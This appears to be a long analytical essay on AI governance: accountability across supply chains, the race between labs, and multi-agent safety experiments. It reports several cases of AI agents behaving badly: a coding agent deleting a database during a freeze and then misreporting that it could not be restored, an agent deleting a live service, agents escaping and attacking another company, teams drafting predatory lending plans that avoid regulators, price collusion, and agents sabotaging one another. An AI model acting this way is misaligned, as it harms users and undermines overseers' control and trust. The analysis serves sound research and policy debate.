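The three-hour limit is out of date. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single model can therefore do much of the work that the patchwork needed a team to do, so general intelligence is less likely to appear first in a network.

The economic argument holds up better. A business may give simple steps to cheap agents even when one expensive model could do the whole job, just as a surgeon who types quickly still employs a secretary. Agents also have different permissions. One may have access to a hospital's records and another the authority to make payments, and a more capable model wouldn't automatically have either.

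Groups can also achieve more than their members can alone. Matija Franklin, one of Tomašev's co-authors, repeated this claim in October in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), a conversation with the philosopher Christian List. Davenport mentions that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. This is some evidence for the power of groups, but very little for a general intelligence forming across a network nobody owns, because the agents all worked for one company, which could watch them and switch them off.

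The case for institutions doesn't depend on the patchwork hypothesis. Two highly capable models from different companies can collude as well as two weak ones, and Tomašev and colleagues intend their framework to cover a world with several AGIs. Dangerous abilities would be easier to catch in more capable agents, because they are more likely to show up when a developer tests a model by itself, but rules would be harder to enforce. An agent that can work for a day without help can also spend that day looking for gaps in the rules, and the AI overseers would have to find them first.

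## Position five: spreading the task weakens accountability

A register of AI agents, as proposed in position four, can show who owns each agent, but not who should be held responsible when one company's model, another company's software and a third company's choice of permissions combine to cause harm. People who hold the fifth position think responsibility becomes harder to assign with every party that takes on a share of the safety work. After a disaster, a developer can always say that one of the resilience programmes, rival AIs or market overseers should have stopped it.

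### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described this difficulty in governments. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. He thought the usual answers, which blame whoever is in charge or blame everyone together, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses that conduct.

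As Thompson pointed out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), people in large organisations often excuse what they did by saying that somebody else would have done it if they hadn't. This fails because if it excuses one of them it excuses them all, and then nobody is responsible. An AI company that publishes a dangerous model can likewise say that a competitor would have published one within the year. It may well be right, but the competitor could use the same excuse.

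In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She found many hands at four levels. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions. Separate groups write separate parts of a program, and some parts come from outside the company. The finished program depends on other programs. Finally, the hardware may be at fault rather than the code. Nissenbaum returned to this argument with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

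Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes the first excuse more believable, because even a good model makes some errors. Machine learning also spreads the work across more people. A small company may adapt a large company's model, which is the work of many people the small company will never meet.

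### Answering, paying and acting

Critics of a shared approach to safety may be worried about accountability, liability or responsibility. Accountability means having to answer for what happened. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which an accountable party must explain and justify itself to a forum, such as an oversight committee, that can question, judge and perhaps punish it. Liability means having to pay. Responsibility, in the sense that matters most for prevention, means having a duty to act, though Thompson uses the word for something closer to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the other aspects of responsibility.

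Suppose a faulty heater burns down a block of flats. The fire brigade has to put out the fire and an insurer has to pay for the damage, although neither is at fault. The heater's manufacturer has to explain to an inquiry how the design passed its tests. Position two amounts to hiring more firefighters, which doesn't excuse the manufacturer. The critics argue that in practice the manufacturer tends to escape accountability anyway, for reasons involving causes, knowledge, incentives and politics.

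### Finding the cause

When a single company makes and runs a product, investigators know where to start. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* shows that responsibility is harder to trace in a machine-learning system. A bias might begin with whoever chose the data and grow when somebody else picks the best-scoring model. Another company might then use that model for a job its makers never intended. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the companies in AI supply chains, adds that few of them keep good records. The result is what it calls a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

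Agents make tracing harder still. *No One to Blame* (2026), which classifies the ways AI accountability fails, points to agents that create other agents and models that learn from other models. The chain of causes can keep growing while investigators try to follow it. An agent may also give a false account of what it did. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a Replit coding agent that wiped a customer's database in 2025, even though he had temporarily forbidden any changes. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it by hand.

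This part of the case is strong but not decisive. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing as a solvable technical problem, and Medsker and Virmani want logs like those in position four so that nobody has to rely on the agent's explanation. Responsibility is already fairly easy to assign in simple cases. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a fare, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

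More fundamentally, Thompson argues that perfect records may not be enough for accountability. Once investigators have found everyone who made a mistake in a large disaster, the mistakes often look small beside the damage. In Critch and Krueger's story, one group deploys a system and another publishes the algorithm that makes it unstoppable. Even a complete log of those events might show two fairly ordinary decisions.

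### Knowing too little

A party that contributes to a harm may not have known about the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation using an AI system may not know its risks. A supplier may know about a risk and keep it confidential. A supplier may have created a risk without noticing. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' products work together, and appear only when the whole system is in use.

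Suppose a hospital buys a program for checking prescriptions, which a software company built on another developer's AI model. The developer knows from its own tests that the model sometimes misreads tables, but hasn't published the results. The software company knows that its program puts doses in tables, but hasn't tested the model on them. The hospital knows neither fact, though someone who knew both would see at once that the program might misread a dose.

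Habit makes this worse. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Widder and Nafus concluded from interviews with engineers that people in such chains take responsibility for the components they control and may ignore harms elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a model that helps a fraudster without having information about the fraud is another case of scattered knowledge, and a critic could say that it gives the developer an excuse.

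Thompson doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse from people who chose not to know or were careless about finding out. To be responsible, an oil executive need only have foreseen that crews under pressure to finish quickly were likely to skip some safety checks, not which crew would skip which check. By the same standard, a company that sells agents with permission to delete files should expect some agents to delete the wrong ones.

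### Four firms and one precaution

Thompson also warns that misplaced responsibility weakens incentives to behave well. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when everyone knows all the facts.

Suppose four firms supply the parts of an AI system. Unless somebody takes a certain precaution, the system will cause an expected loss of 100. An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its probability, so this could be a 1% chance of losing 10,000. Any one of the firms could take the precaution, which costs 30 and removes the danger completely. Somebody should take it, because it saves 70 overall.

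If the four firms share the loss equally, each expects to bear 25. A firm that took the precaution would spend 30 to save itself 25, so none of them takes it. If one firm has to bear the whole loss, spending 30 saves it 100, so it takes the precaution out of self-interest, without inspection or moral pressure.

With ten firms, each would bear only 10 and have even less reason to act. With three, each would bear about 33, just enough to justify spending 30, but each would still prefer to wait for one of the others to do it.

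The law can change this result. Under a negligence rule, a court makes a firm pay if it left out a precaution it reasonably should have taken, and almost any court would consider it reasonable to spend 30 to prevent 100 in harm. If the firms know which of them the court would expect to act, that firm compares 30 with 100 and acts. But if the court would find all four negligent and divide the bill equally, each again compares 30 with 25 and does not act. A negligence rule therefore works best when firms can tell in advance whose job the precaution is.

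The firms can also bargain to share the cost of the precaution. If each pays 7.5, each avoids a loss of 25. Even if two refuse, the other two can pay 15 each and still gain. Bargaining is much harder with many firms. If 1,000 firms shared the loss, each would bear 0.1, and more than 300 would have to agree to pay before any of them gained from it. Bargaining among the firms also fails when the loss falls on strangers who can't make the firms pay for it, because the firms then lose nothing by skipping the precaution.

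Putting the whole loss on one firm doesn't always work either. If there is a 1% chance of a 10,000 loss and the firm is worth only 2,000, it can't lose more than 2,000. Its expected loss is therefore 20, so it won't spend 30 on prevention. This is a serious limit for the disasters that worry people most, which could cost more than any company owns.

There are also some precautions the firms cannot take themselves. Suppose a hospital could prevent the loss by spending 5 on an update that only its own staff can install. If the model's developer has to compensate the hospital in full, the hospital has little reason to install it, and the developer spends 30 on a job that should have cost 5. The developer could pay one hospital to install the update, but it would struggle to make the same arrangement with thousands. Similarly, making a developer pay for every epidemic its model helped to cause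 would not by itself oblige any laboratory to check its DNA orders.

The example therefore supports a narrower claim than critics often make. Sharing the work causes problems when everyone is responsible for the same precaution, but several parties can share it safely if each precaution is the responsibility of a particular party that loses more by neglecting it than by taking it.

### Teaching people to cope

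Critics also fear that a society busy adapting to AI will stop asking companies to change it. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to treating AI's harms as a matter of personal virtue. They begin with fans who criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video. They argue that such criticism draws attention away from the companies and governments that have most of the power.

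Maitra and colleagues compare this with climate change. People called the campaigner Greta Thunberg a hypocrite for using plastic bottles, although individual lifestyles have a limited effect on the climate. Appeals to shop responsibly made a political problem look like a moral one. They see the same thing happening when people propose carbon labels to help users choose efficient AI products, or ask users to save electricity by not thanking chatbots.

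Their other examples concern safety more directly. ChatGPT carries the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," which leaves the checking to the user, though one study found that AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. Character.ai, which offers AI companions, reminds users that the companion isn't a real person. Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers can freely use a product so misleading that it needs such a warning, though they don't think the warnings themselves are foolish.

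Maitra and colleagues argue that calls for users to be careful compete with calls to regulate companies for limited public attention, even though a society could in principle do both. They cite studies of the climate debate in which stories about individual and systemic responsibility tended to displace each other, and they say the story about individual morality often prevails. They don't excuse people who misuse AI, and they accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases an AI had made up. But they want the main remedies to be compensation, product recalls, better design and new laws.

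The critique applies to part of position two. Bernardi and colleagues suggest, among other defences, training office workers to spot fraudulent email, which leaves individuals to cope with a danger that others created. But most of position two consists of collective measures, such as clean indoor air, DNA screening and secure power grids, and several of these need the kind of law that Maitra and colleagues want.

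A subtler version of the worry might still apply to governments, if legislators who had paid for resilience felt that they had dealt with AI. The climate studies give some reason to expect this, but Kapoor and Narayanan see the opposite danger, that governments neglect resilience because it is much easier to give orders to a few companies. It isn't obvious whether work on resilience crowds out regulation of the companies or the reverse.

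### Altman's "bad things"

In October 2026, a remark by Sam Altman brought the dispute into the news. When Politico asked him how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's, he replied that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* that Altman said he wouldn't give up those benefits for a guarantee against major hacks, scams and other misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than harm. He argued that restricting access severely enough to prevent all misuse would also shut people out of decisions about their own future. But he said the world should accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not catastrophic ones.

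In *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that the exception covers a serious loss of control to AI. Altman also rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share the gains, calling this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models.

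Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane': Sam Altman Sparks Horror* (2026) reported the outrage that followed. Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026) disputed the other half of the bargain, arguing that AI's benefits are far smaller than the industry says and depend mostly on what AI might do later. Aronoff's *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026), published the day after the interview, made a point closer to that of Maitra and colleagues. She argued that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

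Much of the outrage seems to miss Altman's exception. The trade he describes is familiar, since people accept that cars will kill some of them. But a driver who causes a crash still has to answer for it, and the driver or an insurer usually has to pay. Position five is about who answers and who pays, and accepting that some harm will happen doesn't settle that. Hugging Face also never agreed to let OpenAI's agents attack it in exchange for better AI.

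The exception also depends on somebody recognising a catastrophic risk in time. OpenAI evidently didn't expect its agents to break out in July, so that attack was hardly a risk people had understood and accepted. If the developer alone decides which risks are bounded, the public relies on the judgement of the party that gains most from going ahead.

Altman now accepts more outside scrutiny than he once did. Axios' *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 he hoped good AI would counteract bad AI, and did not endorse stronger external regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was backing a California law that makes companies report any loss of control over a model, and was asking the state to go further.

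### Shared work without shared blame

Supporters of ecosystem-level safety, which relies on the whole set of AI systems, users and institutions for protection, can answer that sharing the response doesn't require sharing the blame, just as a city can pay for a fire brigade and still prosecute arsonists. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. It adds that holding suppliers responsible shouldn't reduce the duties of the organisation that uses the system. On this view, the prescription program's developer is responsible for withholding test results, and the software company is responsible for not running the test.

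This answer is convincing if somebody makes the division before the harm occurs, because afterwards every party has a reason to dispute what it knew and controlled. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to oversee an organisation's design and recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. He admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more hands, though these have precisely defined duties.

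Thompson's overseers need to be both independent and well informed, and he sees that these requirements can conflict, because people learn most about an organisation by getting close to those inside it. The six METR evaluators with desks at Anthropic know far more than an outsider could, but they work every day among the people they are judging. They also can't order changes, so if Anthropic ignored their warning, Anthropic would be to blame.

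A different reply, from NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game*, is that when a group or a system is at fault, looking for a single person to blame may hide serious problems and make a scapegoat of whoever is chosen. Medsker and Virmani give an example from Amazon. In December 2025 the company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China.

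Amazon blamed the outage on "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than appropriate. But the company's rule requiring two people to approve such a change covered human engineers, and nobody had extended it to agents. Medsker and Virmani apply the researcher M. C. Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to the engineer, who absorbed the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. They fear that many human reviewers of AI decisions will be in the same position, with too little time or information to stop a bad action but enough formal authority to be blamed for it.

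The Amazon case only partly supports this reply. Blaming the engineer drew attention away from the approval rule, but Amazon built the agent, ran the service and wrote the rule. Holding Amazon as a whole accountable would have hidden nothing and would have given the company a reason to find the fault. The risk of scapegoating is greater when the faults lie between companies, as in the prescription program.

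An inquiry can also go too far in avoiding individual blame. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which examined the failures of American agencies at length but deliberately blamed no individual. One of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. Thompson thinks investigators should look for both structural defects and individual mistakes, because they can't separate the two without examining each. At Amazon, that would mean asking who was in charge of the approval rule when the company first let an agent change live systems.

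## Will there be many comparable systems, or one far ahead?

Positions two, three and four would all face a serious problem if one AI system became far stronger than everything else. Buterin concedes that defence would then be unrealistic. Rival AIs couldn't restrain a system much stronger than they are, and the overseers of a market couldn't suspend an agent that could overpower them. All three positions therefore depend on how far ahead the leading developer is and whether its lead is growing.

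### The race that outsiders can see

Among the models that companies have announced, the lead is small and changes hands often. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model had 50. The next day, Google took first place with a model that scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November, Anthropic led again, followed by OpenAI and then Google (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

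Google had been well behind. Its previous large model scored only 30 on an older version of the index, and it went more than seven months without releasing a successor. In September, Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)). A developer can evidently close a large gap in one release, at least if it has Google's money and computers.

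Other tests also show a close race, with different winners. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October on an index from the research group Epoch AI. A month later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from 11 fields, including chip design and finance. Even within the October Intelligence Index, five companies each had a model that came first in at least one of the nine tests.

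The gap between two models on an index depends heavily on which tests the index includes. Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September. After Artificial Analysis changed several of its tests in October, the same two models scored 50 and 57. The rankings are good evidence that several companies have comparable systems, but weak evidence of how close those systems are.

### How far behind open-weight models are

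Open-weight models set a minimum for the AI capabilities everyone else can have, because nobody can withdraw the models once they are released. In its latest general estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a more recent figure for cybersecurity. That figure may matter more here than the general one, since a system trying to defeat its rivals would probably start by hacking them.

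In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the general lag again on 3 December, using a different index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the closed frontier had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

As of June 2026, the average lag between open-weight models and the frontier over 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) got the date in its title by extending the shrinking gap on one index until it reached zero. Dborin didn't trust that result because the average lag wasn't shrinking in the same way.

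Customers also have cheap alternatives to the leading model, which helps keep several developers in business. On the October index, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and cost about an eighth as much per task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open-weight models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. They describe a fear in the industry that models will become interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' profits.

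This is only indirect evidence that switching is easy. A business that changes models still has to retest its software and decide what the new agents are allowed to do. Customers also can't switch to a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

### The models that outsiders can't see

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

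The public rankings are therefore a poor guide to who is ahead. Suppose two companies' public models both score 60, but one company has an internal model that would score 65 and the other has one that would score 90 (the numbers are invented). Outsiders would see a tie. But Mills's sources don't say that either company is ahead of the other, or how large the gap is between internal and public models. Their account is consistent with one company being far ahead, and also with two companies being level with each other and ahead of everyone else.

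Outsiders may soon see even less. Mills reports a debate within both companies about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Someone who holds position one might welcome that as a precaution. It would be a setback for position three, because only the few companies that owned the strongest systems could use them to check anything.

### Whether faster research widens a lead

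A company with a much better internal model can use it to do research, and so perhaps build the next model sooner. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence that this has begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that on tasks with a clear measure of success, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

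METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR stresses the uncertainty and says it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations, both about measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The drop could also mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the rest.

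As in Bostrom's argument, a lead of a few months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. But faster research doesn't always lengthen the lead in time. Suppose company B follows the same path as company A, three months behind, and each advances one step a month. A is then three steps ahead. When A reaches the point where AI doubles the speed of its research, it takes six steps in the next three months while B takes three, so A's lead grows to six steps. B then reaches the same point and doubles its speed too. It now needs three months to cover six steps, so it is still three months behind.

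If research doubled in speed again, A's lead would grow to 12 steps, but B would still be three months behind. Whether that gives A a decisive strategic advantage depends on what A can do in three months with a 12-step lead.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models on the length of task they can finish, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If closed models began to improve twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about three times as long.

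The lead in time grows only if A gains something that B doesn't get when it reaches the same point. That could be money, if A's better model wins customers and A spends the revenue on chips. Secrecy could also extend the lead, if A uses its best model for research and sells only a weaker one.

### What could hold the leader back

Computing power limits how much AI can speed up research, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Suppose researchers spend half of a project thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast. But if the leading company also has the most computing power, this limit slows it less than its rivals.

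Rivals can also copy the leader, as Critch and Krueger expected, and staff who change jobs take ideas with them. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for fear of helping other developers. Someone who stole the weights of the leader's model could have that model within days, without needing the ideas behind it.

Finally, rivals have similar tools. OpenAI expects AI may be doing a significant fraction of its own research by March 2028. A developer without a good research model can rent one, as long as the leading companies keep selling access. If those companies kept their best models internal, they would remove one of the main limits on their own lead.

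### Counting independent powers

Position three requires independent powers, which are easy to overcount because a million agents may all run on models from just three companies. On the October index, the five highest-scoring models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Economists correct for this by squaring each company's share of a market, adding the squares, and dividing one by the total. If three companies' models run 50%, 30% and 20% of a million agents, the squares add up to 0.38, so the effective number of companies is about 2.6. If the models make similar mistakes, the effective number of independent systems may be even lower.

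The number of separate decision-makers depends on the danger. If the worry is that users will give agents harmful instructions, there may be a million, and most of them can help stop the others. If the worry is a flaw in a model, or a developer that seizes power by changing its models, there are three. A government might also take control of every developer in its territory, in which case each country counts as one. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average, though its data end around the start of 2026.

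Unequal access to computing power further reduces the number of comparable systems. A group with an open-weight model and a few rented chips may have a system nearly as clever as a frontier company's, but the company can run millions of copies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. It also reports that hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest data centres, have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

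Some AI developers rent computing power from the companies that own large data centres. Anthropic, for example, has trained models on chips rented from Google, one of its main competitors. The owner can restrain the developer by cutting off its computing power, but the developer can't restrain the owner in the same way. Still, several companies own large data centres, so the concentration of computing power suggests a small group of strong parties more than a single one.

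### Altman's three endgames

Developers themselves seem to regard the outcome as open. In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about what The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* calls "three proposals the industry has discussed." The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) summarises them:

1. An international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would inspect frontier developers and enforce safety standards.
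2. The main laboratories would merge, or work through one international consortium that supplied models to the countries taking part. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
3. One developer would build an AI that improves itself, gain overwhelming economic power, and use it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky.

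Altman favoured the first path and called the third terrible. 龙 adds in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* that he mentioned the third only for completeness, and that OpenAI has to decide within a year which to support. The account comes from two people who knew what he had said, not from an OpenAI publication.

Altman evidently thought a single dominant company was possible enough to need ruling out, though his list doesn't show that any of the three is likely. None of the three leaves many independent developers to check one another without an authority above them, yet later the same month Altman was praising a world of a trillion AIs. He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, which is what one would expect from a company that thinks a lead might become decisive.

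### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be the gap between the best and fifth-best developers, including their internal models, measured every few months. It should compare developers rather than models, because the fifth-best model may belong to one of the two leading companies. It should give the gap in both time and capability, since the capability gap can grow while the time gap stays the same.

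If the fifth-best developer stayed only a few months behind as research sped up, a world of several comparable systems would be more likely, though a large enough lead in capability could still be dangerous. If the delay grew with each generation of models, Bostrom's single system would look much more likely. Knowing each company's share of the world's computing power, and how long rivals take to reproduce a breakthrough, would help to explain the trend and judge whether it was likely to last.

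Nobody outside the companies can currently make the main comparison. METR is unusually well placed to attempt part of it, because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and could give their internal models the same tests. Both companies would have to let it publish the result, and they might be more willing to allow a single figure for the gap than the evidence behind it.

The figure would also have to come out quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but it published that judgement in November, almost four months later. In that time, a company three months ahead of its rivals could have used up its whole lead or made it more permanent.

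## Do safe models make a safe group?

Even if several developers stay roughly level, a world of many AI systems might be fairly easy to keep safe. If safe models always made a safe group, each developer could test its own models, as position one recommends, and there would be much less need for the institutions that position four proposes.

A group doesn't always share the properties of its members, just as a wall of light bricks can be heavy. A group of AI agents could be more or less reliable than each agent alone. Suppose each agent gets one job in ten wrong. If three agents do the same job independently and vote, at least two of them will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three work in a chain, each relying on the one before, the chance of a mistake somewhere is 27%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when groups amplify errors and when they dampen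 them.

### One agent against a team

The simplest test is to give the same job to a single agent and to a team of agents that all run the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 tasks, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of them, a client asked a consultancy for a business plan. The researchers based each of these on a US federal agency's action against a company. The other two were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and the false articles tended to attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

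Each consultancy team had 3 to 16 agents, which had roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed one another. An AI grader scored each plan from 0 to 1 for business value and for ethics. Shen and colleagues use "ethics" to mean how closely the plan kept to the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

In one task, a regional bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent recognised the most profitable option as predatory lending and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances instead. The team's plan, described in a blog post by Shen and colleagues, was to find customers in low-income areas and offer them 18-month loans that refinanced automatically. It also included steps to minimise regulators' scrutiny. The single agent scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, and the team scored 0.35 and 0.8.

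Refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Single agents refused outright more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the single agents' lead on the grader's original seven-point scale fell only from 2.92 points to 2.27. Human raters also scored 74 of the plans without knowing which came from teams, and gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, but their scores show that the gap doesn't depend on an AI grader's judgment.

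The agents' messages suggest how the teams went wrong. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering the plan as a whole. Some agents emailed ethical objections, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a second agent to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The second agent approved it without comment, even though it had built a more balanced program itself. This resembles the problem of many hands that Thompson described among officials, except that the agents were all copies of one model.

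The effect depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

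The newer model nearly closed the gap in consultancy and sepsis treatment. In the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, but neither is a good counterexample, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5 Mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The study is therefore strong evidence that agents that behave well alone can behave badly as a team, but weak evidence about how often this happens, particularly with the models of late 2026.

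### Claude agents as equals

Agents in those teams shared a client and a goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments in which Claude agents mostly met as equals, sometimes with competing interests. It starts from the observation that agents are good at using one another as tools but much worse at dealing with each other as peers.

In a pricing game, three to eight agents ran competing businesses that paid the same wholesale price, and each agent tried to maximise its own profit. In games of this kind, customers buy from whoever charges least. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for a product and charge 16, and 300 customers split equally among them (all numbers except the wholesale price are invented). Each seller earns 600. A seller that cuts its price to 15 wins all the customers and earns 1,500, until the others cut their prices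 too. Competition should therefore push the price down towards 10.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. They could coordinate without talking because a seller gains little from cutting its price if its rivals see the cut and match it immediately.

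In another experiment, agents used a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Requesting a place often is a sensible tactic for one agent, but it fails when every agent does it.

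Anthropic thinks such failures are more likely among agents that run the same model, because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once. Anthropic expects less conformity in ordinary use, since agents will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude.

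The agents were also poor at pooling what they knew. In a hidden-information task, groups of four chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. To choose correctly, the agents had to share their private facts and give them more weight than the apparent consensus. Groups of Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models managed only 17 to 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

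A related test measured the opposite weakness, believing false reports. An agent made decisions using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could catch it by comparing reports. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more sceptical would help them with the liar but hurt them in the hidden-information task, where they need to believe a lone dissenter. Brin's informers would face both problems, because AIs that police one another have to believe true accusations and reject false ones.

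### Three agents and one server

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible goals. Each copy had to rewrite the same program on the same server, but in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and responded with sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work.

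Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, each lasting up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in.

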